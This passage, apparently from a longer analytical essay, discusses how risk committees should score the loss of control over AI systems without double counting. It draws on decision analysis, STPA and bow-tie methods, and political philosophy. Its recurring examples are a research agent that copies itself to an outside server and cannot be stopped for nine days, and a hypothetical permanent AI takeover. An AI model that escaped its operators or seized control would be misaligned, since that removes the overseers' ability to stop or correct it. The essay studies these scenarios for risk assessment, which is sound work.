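All of these sums treat lost control and hospital damage as measurable on one scale, with a unit of each counting equally. A critic could object that no such scale exists, because hospital damage is measured in euros and injured patients, and being unable to stop a machine for nine days can't be measured in either. If the critic is right, v + c has no meaning, and neither does the claim that a register exceeds it by 40.

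The objection succeeds against a register that adds levels. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which grades unsafe medical advice from AI models on a scale from 0 to 5, does not sum its grades because they are only ranks. Giving different harms the same level does not create a unit for adding them either. The highest level on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used covers both more than a million deaths and a global collapse of democracy or a permanent authoritarian regime. They admit that these examples may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

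We can set a unit by asking people what they would give up. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a doctor with several job offers. If she is indifferent between a post in Los Angeles at $100,000 and an equally prestigious one in Ann Arbor at $120,000, then living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. The operations director could likewise compare a nine-day escape that certainly does no damage with an ordinary accident, under full control, that costs the company a known sum. If the two seem equally bad to her when the accident costs €100,000, then v is 10 units. Deaths could serve as the unit instead, as in Wisakanto and colleagues' severity table.

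The unit affects what people can conclude from the total. In euros, zero means no loss, so it makes sense to call one total double another. Many decision analysts score options from 0 to 100, where 0 may mean only the worst option under review. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, warns that differences between such scores have meaning but ratios do not. On such a scale, a score inflated by double counting can still push one risk above another, but it would be meaningless to say that the register has doubled the risk.

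Trade-offs against money have an advantage over asking how much worse one thing is than another. Smith and Dyer report that some economists distrust that question because it corresponds to no choice anyone could face. One of them, Mark Machina, wrote that he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." A choice between an escape and a bill for €100,000 is easy to understand. One limit, which Smith and Dyer point out, is that in public bodies the expert whose judgement matters may be far removed from whoever pays. The same may be true of an operations director who does not control the budget.

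Some people will refuse to name any price. For them v + c is undefined, and the committee should not add the parts. Contamination would still distort the committee's judgement. If fear for the hospitals has raised the entry for losing control, and the hospitals also have their own entry, a reader who weighs the two entries by eye will give the hospitals too much weight.

### When the parts can be added

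Scores can be added only if they share a common unit and are independent. Dodgson and colleagues test for independence by asking whether people can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. Their example is a trifle, a layered dessert. Nobody can say how much a certain amount of custard adds to it without knowing how much jelly and sponge there is, so adding up separate scores for the ingredients will not show which trifle people prefer.

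The two parts of the severity score are independent if being unable to stop the agent is equally bad whatever state the hospitals are in. This can be true even though losing control of the agent makes a hospital outage more likely, because this kind of independence concerns what people value, not what causes what.

The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to take notice when somebody hesitates to give a score because "it depends" on another criterion. The security director would hesitate for this reason, since he cannot rate the escape until he knows what the copy could reach. In his case, hesitation is a sign of contamination, which a clearer question might remove. But an assessor who silently assumes an attack on a hospital will give a contaminated score without hesitating, so the absence of hesitation does not prove that λ is 0.

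Adding scores formally requires mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which people would trade one criterion for another does not depend on the level of any third. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, which covers how medical treatments are assessed, reports that adding is by far the most common rule in that field, and that many models that use it break this condition or have overlapping criteria.

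With three or more criteria, mutual preferential independence guarantees that the criteria can be given scores that add. A register with only an intrinsic part and a consequence part has just two criteria. Smith and Dyer note that two criteria need a separate condition, which roughly requires that trade-offs made from different starting points be consistent with each other.

Even then, the scores people give in answer to simple questions may not be the ones that add up correctly. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a formula in which the value of a life is its quality multiplied by the square root of its length in years and by a term for income. Raising the quality from 0.2 to 1 is then worth seven times as much to someone with 49 years to live as to someone with one. A person who rates quality and length each without thinking of the other can produce scores whose sum puts lives in the wrong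 order.

To rule this out, analysts need what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same at every level of the others. For the register, losing control would have to make matters worse by 10 units whether or not the hospitals go down. That may be false, because people might find it much worse to be unable to stop a system while it is shutting down hospitals than while it sits idle. *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis?*, a survey of such methods, calls such effects interactions between criteria and reports that only 11% of the studies it examined considered them.

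Suppose the intrinsic part is 10 units if no outage follows an escape and 30 if one does. If an outage follows one escape in ten, the intrinsic part averages 12 and the correct total is 92. A committee that considered only escapes without an outage would enter 10. Its total would be too low by 2, a small error compared with the excess of 40 from a half-contaminated score. The interaction would matter more if outages were more likely. If 90% of escapes led to an outage, the intrinsic part would average 28, and the same committee would miss almost two-thirds of it.

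## What could be bad about control loss when no damage follows

*What it means for an event to harm*, a paper on the concept of harm, uses two examples from the philosopher Ben Bradley to separate extrinsic harm from intrinsic harm. Smoking is extrinsically bad for people because it causes illnesses such as lung cancer, while pain is intrinsically bad for whoever feels it, even if nothing else comes of it. The security director thinks of losing control as something like smoking, and the operations director thinks of it as at least partly like pain. In the worked example, the intrinsic part, v, was 10 units, but nobody gave a reason for that figure. If losing control is bad only because of what it leads to, v should be 0.

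Two thought experiments help to isolate what is bad about control loss itself. The first changes the story of the nine-day escape. In the original, the copy did no damage but could have, so an assessor who is alarmed by the near miss is rating the danger. To isolate the intrinsic part, the escape must not add to the chance of damage either. Suppose, then, that the outside server was in a locked building and lost its network connection as soon as the copy arrived, and that the engineers could not reach the building's owner for nine days. The copy ran the whole time and nobody could stop it, but the hospitals were in no more danger than before.

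The other is a permanent takeover by an AI system that governs well. It does the work of every government, and nobody can ever remove or overrule it. People live as long, earn as much and face the same risk of war and epidemics as they would have under human governments. They are no better off, because a better world would spoil the test. If the takeover prevented damage, its consequence part would be negative, and an assessor who also let the benefits lower the score for lost control would count them twice. The total in the register would then be too low.

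### Domination

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers taking permanent control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster, because pets are under their owners' control even when the owners are kind.

His argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Its best-known living exponent, Philip Pettit, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

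Domination depends on what the stronger party could do, not on how likely it is to do it. Control loss can therefore bring domination without changing the damage or the chance of damage. In the takeover, the AI system might leave everyone alone for a thousand years and still dominate them.

One objection is that a ruler who interferes only for people's good is not acting arbitrarily. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI system. He finds it harder to answer the case of a system guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, and admits that it pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He answers that people would be free only if the system could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such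 a system.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, raises a more troubling objection. If Sparrow is right, we should also hope that God does not exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives and nobody could remove him. Many people hope the opposite. Luck concludes that we should want only as much freedom as we can have while leaving someone able to stop us when that is the right thing to do. He compares this with parents' power over their children, which the children can't check but few people would want to take away.

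To support this, Luck describes two futures in which a decadent humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, a friendly AI system cannot act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the system can overrule people and does so in time. Luck thinks the second future is better, and it is hard to disagree.

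But the two futures have very different consequences, so comparing them doesn't show how bad domination is when the consequences are equal. It shows that domination can be worth accepting for a better outcome. Luck writes that the good done by interfering has to be weighed against the loss of freedom, which suggests that the loss is itself bad. Elsewhere he goes further and suggests that only wrongful domination should trouble us. On that view, v would be 0 for a takeover by a system that always had the right motives. The comparison with parents gives this only weak support because, as Luck accepts, children need someone to overrule them in ways that adults don't.

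Some of Sparrow's objections belong elsewhere in the register. He expects people to flatter the system, to fear that their luck will run out, and to have trouble making plans while they worry about how their superiors will react. These are effects of domination on people's lives, so an assessor who finds the argument convincing has to leave them out of v and keep only the claim that it is bad to live at another's mercy.

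The argument does not support the operations director's view. A copy on a disconnected server cannot interfere in anyone's choices, so it dominates no one, however long it runs. If the nine days were bad in themselves, they must have been bad for some other reason.

### A say in the future

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. He defines domination as illegitimate power over people. He does not count a basketball coach's power over the players, because they consent to it and it is for their good. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a good life, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer have any influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales asks how likely each is, and mostly leaves open how bad they would be.

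Incapacitation mostly amounts to downstream damage, since a register would already list hunger and isolation under other headings. The good takeover excludes incapacitation by design, but people in it are still disenfranchised. They have food and friends but decide nothing about where civilisation is heading. Bales gives an example that separates disenfranchisement from incapacitation almost completely. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say.

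Martha Nussbaum's philosophy gives one reason to think loss of control is bad in itself. She lists ten capabilities that belong to a dignified life. One is control over one's environment, which includes the right to take part in politics. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that she values these capabilities as ends as well as means. If she is right, people who lose the right to take part in politics have lost something even if the new ruler passes exactly the laws they would have voted for.

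*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, argues against assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and argues that an aligned AI system (one with the goals its makers intended) could be better on every count, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. These are good reasons to expect better decisions, which belong in the consequence part. Better decisions could easily outweigh people's loss of a say without showing that the loss itself is harmless.

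The complaint that most people have almost no say in the course of civilisation today is harder to answer. On Bales's definition, humanity would still be enfranchised if a single human dictator decided everything. The dictator's subjects would lose little if an AI system replaced the dictator. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. How bad a takeover is in itself must therefore depend on who had control before and how widely they shared it. A register that gives v the same value for every country and form of government does not reflect these differences.

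Disenfranchisement also makes extinction more likely, because it takes decisions away from people who care whether humanity survives. That added risk belongs entirely in the consequence part of the score. An assessor who rates disenfranchisement itself as terrible partly because he is thinking of extinction has counted a consequence as part of the harm itself, even if he describes his reason as a concern for democracy.

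Nyholm offers the operations director a smaller version of the same idea for the nine-day escape. Philosophers have often treated self-control as good in itself, as part of virtue, dignity or autonomy. Nyholm suggests that an organisation that pursues its goals through an AI system acts through that system, so controlling it is a form of self-control. On this view, a company that loses control of its agent is a little like a drunk driver who can't steer and has failed in some way even if the road is empty.

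This argument depends on whether the agent is an extension of the company. Nyholm thinks that control over a pure tool is valuable only as a means, so losing that control would not be bad in itself. The research agent plans and runs experiments for the company, so it seems closer to an employee's hands than to a pure tool. Even then, Nyholm says only that such control could be good in itself, in certain respects. That allows a v above 0 for the nine days, but it would be hard to justify a severity of 4 on that basis.

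### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

Someone might think the intrinsic part is the danger itself. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who points a gun at her sleeping housemate and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Nearly everyone agrees that she did something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether she harmed her housemate. If exposure to a risk is itself a harm, the original escape harmed the hospitals' patients before anything happened to them, and an assessor might want to enter that harm under v.

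Claire Finkelstein argues that risk can be a harm because people want not to be at risk, and exposing them to it frustrates that desire. Bowen describes a dilemma that critics have raised for this view. The view could rely on people's actual desires, but Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, including to be at risk, and John Oberdiek objects that they often want what is bad for them. It could instead rely on what people would want if they knew all the facts, but then the risk seems to vanish, since they would know, for example, whether a gun was going to fire.

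Bowen thinks this need not defeat Finkelstein's view, because a person can know everything about the odds without knowing the result. He still concludes, on other grounds, that risk is rarely or never harmful. Others, including Oberdiek and Adriana Placani, hold that risk can be a harm, and Oberdiek's argument does not depend on people's desires.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk cannot set back anyone's interests, although imposing it may still be wrong. In one of his examples, a machine draws one of twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at a man on a park bench if the number is 13. Suppose a perfect predictor tells a guardian of the man's interests that 13 won't come up. The guardian would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, which Rowe takes to show that the risk itself does the man no harm.

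Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the example contains no risk. He takes an objective risk to be the best judgement anyone could make from the facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the chance that the gun will fire is zero. Otherwise, the man may face a real risk, and his guardian might well pay to remove it. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the claim that unwanted risks can harm people, but describes the opposite view as dominant.

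A risk committee can decide whether exposure to risk belongs in v without settling whether exposure is itself a harm. In the version of the escape with the disconnected server, the chance of a hospital outage does not rise, so nobody is exposed to extra risk. So even if exposure is a harm, none of it belongs in v. It could only be a further harm caused by the rise in danger, alongside the consequence part, c.

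Scoring the exposure as a separate harm would invite double counting. Suppose a guardian of the hospitals' interests would pay €800,000 to remove the extra danger that an escape brings. That sum is 80 units, exactly c in the worked example, so the score for the outages already accounts for it. A committee that entered 80 for the exposure and 80 for the outages would count the same danger twice and reach a total of 170 instead of 90. To show that the exposure is a separate harm, the committee would need a guardian who would pay more than €800,000. Even then, the extra might only show that she dislikes large losses more than the euro figures allow for, in which case the committee should correct the severity of the outage.

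Negligence law similarly distinguishes wrongdoing from harm. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) explain that people cannot sue someone who carelessly endangered them if no harm resulted. They want courts to allow such claims by dropping the requirement of harm, so their proposal doesn't depend on treating risk as an injury. A company could likewise record a reckless near miss as a serious breach of its rules and discipline those responsible, without rating the outcome as more severe.

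### Distress at having lost control

When the housemate learns what happened, she may be terrified, buy a lock, sleep at friends' houses or move out. Bowen accepts that these are harms, but calls them contingent effects of the risk, because she might never have found out. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of Oberdiek's work, reports that Oberdiek also thinks the victim's distress can't be what makes it wrong to impose a risk.

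The same test applies to the staff of the company whose agent escaped. If the engineers had discovered the escape only after it was over, nobody would have been distressed during the nine days, but the copy would have been just as impossible to stop. In the takeover, people might be miserable, indifferent or relieved, but they would have equally little control in each case. Distress is therefore a possible effect of losing control.

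This is a reason not to put it in v, as an assessor might if they followed Gomez's view that losing control is a psychological harm. Feeling helpless may be part of losing control for people who know about the loss, but the bad thing is then the feeling. A register can give that feeling its own line, with its own likelihood. If 20 employees would each take three days off, at a cost of €500 a day, the line would show €30,000, or 3 units, and more if the company also put a price on their suffering. The committee would multiply this by the chance that the staff find out.

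Much of the employees' distress may be fear for the hospitals, but scoring it separately does not count an outage twice, because the people who suffer from an outage are the patients.

### Lost options and irreversibility

The takeover is permanent, which seems to make it much worse than a nine-day escape. Economists can put a figure on permanence. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness, when people will later learn more about what they have given up. They showed that anyone making such a decision should count the lost chance to act on that knowledge as a cost. The value of that chance is usually called option value.

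The size of an option's value depends on consequences, even though a person loses the option whether or not she would ever have used it. Suppose that under a permanent AI government there is a 10% chance that its rules will do 1,000 units of damage after thirty years. People in control would notice in time and change the rules, but people without control could not. The ability to change the rules is then worth 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 units. The consequence part of the score is also 100 units, because the takeover has raised the chance of this damage from zero to 10%. An assessor who entered the first figure in v and the second in the consequence part would count the same damage twice.

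A scale can legitimately score lost options on a separate line only if the consequence part leaves them out. That could easily happen, since assessors tend to forecast the damage they can already imagine, and people keep options open because they will learn things they can't yet foresee. The committee would have to write down which later mistakes each figure covers. In the thought experiment, this kind of option value is zero because the system's rules never turn out worse than people's own would have been.

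In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied people who want to keep their options open, preferring a longer menu to a shorter one although they will eat only one dish. He showed that, under certain conditions, they behave as if they were unsure what they will want to eat later, so flexibility is valuable to them for what it lets them get. If someone is sure what she will want, and sure that the AI system will provide it, but still minds that she can't choose, she wants a say. Losing that say belongs in v, but v already includes it under disenfranchisement, so a separate entry for lost options would count it twice.

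*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, another forum post, mixes the two. It argues that AI systems can use up people's options and capacities for future action even when the systems do what people intend and do not seek power. An assessor who accepts this should count the lost options in the consequence part if people would have used them to avoid later losses.

### The case for setting the intrinsic part to zero

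On a purely instrumental view, none of these arguments adds anything to v. People want control over AI systems only because it keeps them safe and gets them what they want. A loss of control that affects neither their safety nor what they get is therefore not bad. Nyholm observes that writers on AI control, such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, usually discuss it as a means to safety.

If losing control is bad only because of the damage it can cause, there is a good explanation for why so many people feel otherwise. In ordinary life, losing control of a car, a dog or a chemical plant is nearly always dangerous. People who learn to dread the loss will still dread it in an invented case where they are told nothing can go wrong, and they may mistake this habit for a judgement about intrinsic value. Nobody can rule this out by thinking harder about the case, because the same habit will influence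 their response each time.

Control is also not always good. Nyholm's plainest example is slavery, in which one person's control over another is bad in itself. More control can even make people less safe, as in his example of a self-driving car that obeys its passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway. If AI systems ever became persons, full control over them would be wrong as slavery is, and losing it might be good apart from the danger, in which case v would be negative. Nyholm doubts that AI systems will become persons, though he thinks complete control over robots that look and act like people could already be distasteful because of what it represents.

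These points refute the claim that losing control is always bad in itself. They are weaker objections to the arguments from domination and disenfranchisement, which concern people's control over their own lives rather than over a machine. If it is wrong for one person to be another's slave, that is a reason to worry about people who live at the mercy of an AI system.

The instrumental view is easiest to accept for the nine-day escape and harder to accept for the takeover. In the escape, the only remaining objection is that the company failed to control itself, and a committee could reasonably give that no weight once it has counted the engineers' time. In the takeover, someone who holds the view has to say that two worlds are equally good if their people are equally healthy, rich and safe, even if people govern themselves in one and never will again in the other. That position is consistent,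 and no experiment could disprove it. A committee that adopts it should enter 0 and explain why. Otherwise, the committee has to get its figure by asking people how bad the loss of control is when the consequences are held fixed.

### One agent and all of humanity

Sorting the candidates shows how little the two cases have in common.

| Candidate | Nine-day escape, server disconnected | Permanent takeover, good government | Place in the register |
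|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | None | Everyone, for good | Intrinsic part |
| Lost say or self-control | One company, over one agent | All of humanity, over its future | Intrinsic part |
| Extra exposure to risk | None | None | Beside the consequence part, if it adds anything |
| Distress | Only if staff find out | Only if people mind | Its own line |
| Lost options | None that matter | None, while the system governs as well as people would | Consequence part |

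Both entries that belong in the intrinsic part are far larger for the takeover than for a runaway agent, so "loss of control" can't have a single v. A committee that based v on how people feel about an AI government and applied it to each runaway agent would rate the agents far too high, even if it kept all downstream damage out of the score.

A committee also cannot find the figure for humanity's loss of control by adding up small losses. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people hold control at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The company in the story could not get one agent to stop, but it still decided what research to do and how to spend its money. Even if a thousand companies each had such an escape in the same week, people would still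 run their own governments.

The good AI government might meet many of people's goals, perhaps more reliably than they are met now, but only as long as it chose to. Nobody could set a goal that it had to follow. People would have lost control at the highest level, and that loss could be complete even if every household appliance and office agent did exactly what its user asked.

Such a loss might also happen without any incident that would prompt someone to add a row to a risk register. According to *human empowerment in an ai society*, a forum post on gradual disempowerment, people could hand over power bit by bit until the economy, the state and culture hardly relied on them. A register that scored only escaped agents would miss this. One that included it would need a separate row stating who had lost control, over what and for how long, with its own intrinsic score rather than one copied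 from the row for a single agent.

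## Separating the two parts when the register is built

Before scoring begins, a committee can prevent much double counting by deciding which entries may receive a score. Safety engineers, decision analysts and philosophers have developed ways to separate what matters for its own sake from what matters because of something else. They developed these methods mostly for other problems, and no single method catches every overlap.

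### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) separates losses from the hazards that can lead to them. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", and a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions.

Stakeholders can rank the losses, and analysts then prioritise everything else by the losses it leads to. Analysts write these losses in brackets after each hazard. A register can follow the same rule by giving severities only to losses.

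Loss of control can go on both lists, but the two entries then need different wording. The loss entry should describe what somebody loses, without mentioning particular components or causes, which the *Handbook* tells analysts to keep out of losses. The hazard entry should describe a state of the system that its designers can prevent. For the runaway research agent, the entries might read:

- Loss: the company cannot direct or stop work that is being done in its name.
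- Hazard: an agent is running on a machine where the company cannot shut it down [leads to the loss above and to harm to patients].

If both entries were worded "loss of control of the agent", the hazard would lead to itself, and assessors could not tell which meaning to score.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) word the harm and the cause separately in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses AI coding agents that a developer uses internally. One of their six losses is "Loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase". One of their eight hazards is a deployment with dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. They link this hazard to the loss of control and also to losses of reputation and revenue. A register that gave the hazard its own severity, in addition to those of the three losses, would count all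 three twice.

The *Handbook*'s own examples separate hazards from losses less clearly. One hazard is that a drone does not complete its surveillance mission, which is almost the same event as the loss it leads to, "loss of mission", since surveillance missions are among the examples given for that loss.

Scoring only losses does not remove every overlap, because one loss can cause another. Carlucci and colleagues' list of losses includes legal standing, reputation and revenue, and a company that breaks the law may lose its reputation and then its customers. All three count as losses because the definition requires only that stakeholders find them unacceptable. Under STPA, an assessor can therefore still include lost revenue in the score for reputation, or the hospitals in the score for control.

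The list also depends on whose losses the analyst includes. Carlucci and colleagues take the developer and its executives as the stakeholders. They treat deaths as losses to society and leave those losses out of their analysis. That makes sense for a model of one company, but a risk committee that copied the list would have no entry for a hospital outage, and the consequence part would be missing.

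An analysis can also omit the intrinsic part. In a worked example by Barrett and colleagues, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots in chat groups, and the only listed loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. In one scenario, the agent finds better signs of a plot than its controllers' search terms and stops following them. If it then caught every plot, the analysis would record no loss, even though the controllers could no longer direct the agent.

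### Control loss at the centre of a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, called the top event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may prevent the top event, and barriers on the right may limit what follows. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top events* describes the top event as the point at which people lose control of a hazard. Its example is a driver losing control of a car on a busy motorway, which is unsafe but not yet an accident. A collision would go on the right. A companion page, *Consequences*, says that analysts usually judge severity by the loss or damage caused by the events on the right.

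In a register, the top event therefore has a likelihood but no severity of its own. If the research agent's escape is the top event, the danger to the hospitals appears once, on the right of the diagram, and there is no separate control score that could also include it. The committee still has to count only the rise in the chance of an outage, from 2% to 10%, not the full 10% that the diagram shows.

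The rule works only if the top event is in the right place, and analysts have no standard for choosing it. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022) says there is no agreed definition of a good top event and warns against confusing it with an outcome. The UK authority suggests moving the top event left or right if the diagram misses what the analysts care about. If the committee moves it left, to "the agent obtains a password it should not have", then "nobody can stop the agent" becomes a consequence with its own severity, beside the hospital outage it may cause, and the same double counting is possible again.

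Some losses of control may have no clear top event. Carlucci and colleagues decided against bow-ties partly because the method assumes an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, says loss of control is often a series of breaches, each of which can make the next more likely. For example, AI-generated propaganda might weaken political oversight, and weaker oversight might let developers deploy more dangerous systems.

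Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the assumptions about accident causes behind bow-ties and similar tools are no longer complete. She is a leading advocate of STPA, so she is not neutral, but ICAO also says that bow-ties are most valuable for hardware and simple systems with little software or human involvement. A bow-tie suits the nine-day escape, which began when the agent copied itself, but it would suit a slow transfer of government to AI systems much less well.

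### Asking why it matters

Decision analysts have a more direct test. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are important in themselves, from means objectives, which are important only because they help to achieve fundamental ones. On a pipeline project, following safety procedures helps to ensure good construction, which helps to prevent accidents, which helps to prevent deaths. Only preventing deaths is a fundamental objective. Keeney says scoring means objectives alongside fundamental ones is double counting.

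People can find the fundamental objectives by asking why they care about something, then asking the same about each answer until they have no further reason to give. A register should score only the outcomes they reach at that point.

If the chair of the risk committee asks the security director why it matters that nobody could stop the agent, he will say that it might have attacked a hospital and, if pressed, that patients would suffer. Their suffering is his final reason, so he gives loss of control no score as a harm in itself. The operations director's final reason may be that a company ought to be able to stop whatever it has started, in which case she does give it a score.

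Many people would say that control matters both for its own sake and as a means to other ends. The committee has to follow each reason separately, and the control score should cover only the value of control for its own sake. Keeney applied the same principle when he accepted a score for bear habitat, provided that it excluded the bears themselves.

Keeney advises each member of a group to write down their own values before the group discusses them, because people tend to anchor on what others say. He also reports that people typically list only about half the values that matter to them in a decision. If the security director spoke first and described a hospital without power, the operations director might never mention her own reason, and the committee would score the intrinsic part at 0 by accident.

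Where the answers stop also depends on the decision. According to a summary of Keeney's book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision can be a means in another. Stopping the agent was the end goal for the engineers on call during the escape, but for the company's board it may be only a means of keeping people safe. A register that combines rows from several teams could therefore count one team's end as a separate harm when another team has already scored it as a means. To avoid this, one group should apply the test to the whole register.

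### Outcomes that contain one another

Double counting can still occur when every outcome on the list matters in itself, because one outcome can be part of another. Suppose a woman enjoys a beer one evening. Her enjoyment is good in itself, and so is the evening, partly because it includes the enjoyment. Anyone who adds the value of the evening to the value of the enjoyment counts the enjoyment twice, even though neither caused the other.

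The usual division between ends and means doesn't reveal this error, because both the evening and the enjoyment can have intrinsic value. Keeney's procedure works better because its user also checks whether each value is part of a more general one.

Gilbert Harman, and later Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, argued that some intrinsic value is basic. Something has basic intrinsic value if it is good or bad in itself regardless of its connections to other things that are good or bad in themselves. The enjoyment of an evening has basic value, but the evening itself does not, to the extent that it is good because of the enjoyment. To avoid counting the same value twice, people should add up only the basic values.

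In a register, "collapse of essential services" might consist of power cuts, closed hospitals and empty shops. If those three have their own scores, the collapse should not have a separate score unless it includes something they leave out.

The distinction is harder to apply to the intrinsic part of control loss. *What Is Basic Intrinsic Value?* (2021) argues that neither Zimmerman's definition nor a later one by Timothy Perrine is satisfactory. One of its objections to Zimmerman concerns states that exist in virtue of one another. The permanent takeover by a good AI government may be such a case. People live at the system's mercy, and they have no say in the future at least partly because they cannot remove the system. A committee does not have to decide whether these are two bad things or one thing described in two ways. It can ask for one score that covers both, which avoids adding two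 scores that may overlap.

### A bow-tie with overlapping consequences

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026) presents a bow-tie diagram with a number for every part, covering the period up to 2070. The top event is people losing control of an advanced AI system that can pursue its own strategies. The diagram has six threats on the left and six consequences on the right, all with barriers. The researchers used published work to estimate how likely each threat is and how often each barrier would fail, then ran 1,000 simulations that varied these estimates within set ranges.

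The study reports a median probability of 12.8% for the top event and, if that event occurs, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers take this low figure as a sign that safeguards can limit the harm even after people have lost control.

Their formula does not match that label:

expected severity = sum over the consequences of (probability of the top event × chance that the barriers fail × severity)

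The formula multiplies by the probability of the top event, 0.128, so 1.85 is an average over all outcomes, including the 87% in which people keep control. Dividing 1.85 by 0.128 gives a severity of about 14.5 if people lose control, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

The central estimates in the study's appendix give nearly the same result.

| Consequence | Chance after control loss | Severity | Chance × severity |
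|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Societal and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.9 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 39% | 9 | 3.5 |
| Marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 22.75% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Cascading failures of several systems | 27.5% | 10 | 2.8 |
| Total | | | 14.1 |

Multiplying 14.1 by 12.8% gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85, so the published figure already includes the chance that people lose control. The small difference probably comes from the ranges in the simulation. A committee that believed the label would enter 1.85 as the severity and multiply it by 12.8% again, getting 0.24, about an eighth of the published figure.

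The total of 14.1 has no meaning on a scale where extinction scores 10. It is above 10 because the researchers add the severities of consequences that can occur together. The chances in the table add up to 162%, so in the model, each loss of control leads to an average of 1.6 of these consequences.

Among the consequences, lock-in and marginalisation also partly restate the top event. The study's introduction lists irreversible disempowerment as a possible result of losing control, and explains it as "humans lose agency and control of AI decision-making". The barriers also suggest this overlap. Spare, decentralised infrastructure could limit an infrastructure collapse even while the AI system remained out of control, but the barriers against marginalisation are emergency shutdown, emergency isolation and international enforcement, and the first two work mainly by restoring human control.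 Much of the 22.75% is therefore the chance that the loss of control lasts. Irreversible value lock-in is also one of the six threats, so it appears on both sides of the diagram.

The line for cascading failures overlaps with the lines for infrastructure, the economy and supplies, because a cascade consists of several such systems failing together. The reason given in the appendix for the cascade's severity of 10 is that the failures could compound and lead to extinction, which the marginalisation line also covers.

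The UK Civil Aviation Authority's advice to merge consequences with identical controls would not catch these overlaps, because the six lines have different barriers.

On the left of the diagram, the researchers add the probabilities of the six threats as if no two could both lead to a loss of control. That makes little difference, because each path has a probability below 3%. Treating the paths as independent would lower the central estimate only from 12.4% to 11.8%.

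### The same consequences without the overlap

The right-hand side needs separate lines for control and damage to remove the overlaps. The control lines record whether people regain control. The damage lines record only the worst damage that occurs, so exactly one damage line applies each time.

Most of the probabilities can come from the study. Its 22.75% for marginalisation can serve as a rough chance that people never regain control, though using its figure for lock-in instead would give 39%. For the damage, we can assume that a cascade means the collapse of exactly two of the three systems (infrastructure, the economy and supplies). The study's chances for the three collapses add up to 72.5%. This total counts each cascade twice, so the 27.5% chance of a cascade contributes 55 percentage points. The remaining 17.5% is the chance that only one system collapses.

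The study gives no separate chance of extinction, so we assume it is 5%. We also assume that extinction begins with a cascade and happens only if people never regain control. A cascade that people survive scores 9, the lower end of the range in the appendix. A single collapse scores 8, although the study gives economic breakdown a 7.

| Part | Outcome after control loss | Chance | Severity | Chance × severity |
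|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People regain control | 77% | Score for a temporary loss | To be set |
| Control | People survive but never regain control | 18% | Score for a permanent loss | To be set |
| Damage | Extinction | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Damage | Two systems collapse and people survive | 22.5% | 9 | 2.0 |
| Damage | One system collapses | 17.5% | 8 | 1.4 |
| Damage | None of these | 55% | 0 | 0 |

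The average damage after a loss of control is now 3.9 instead of 14.1. Multiplying 3.9 by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives 0.5. Extinction has no control score because its own score already covers the fact that nobody is left to have a say.

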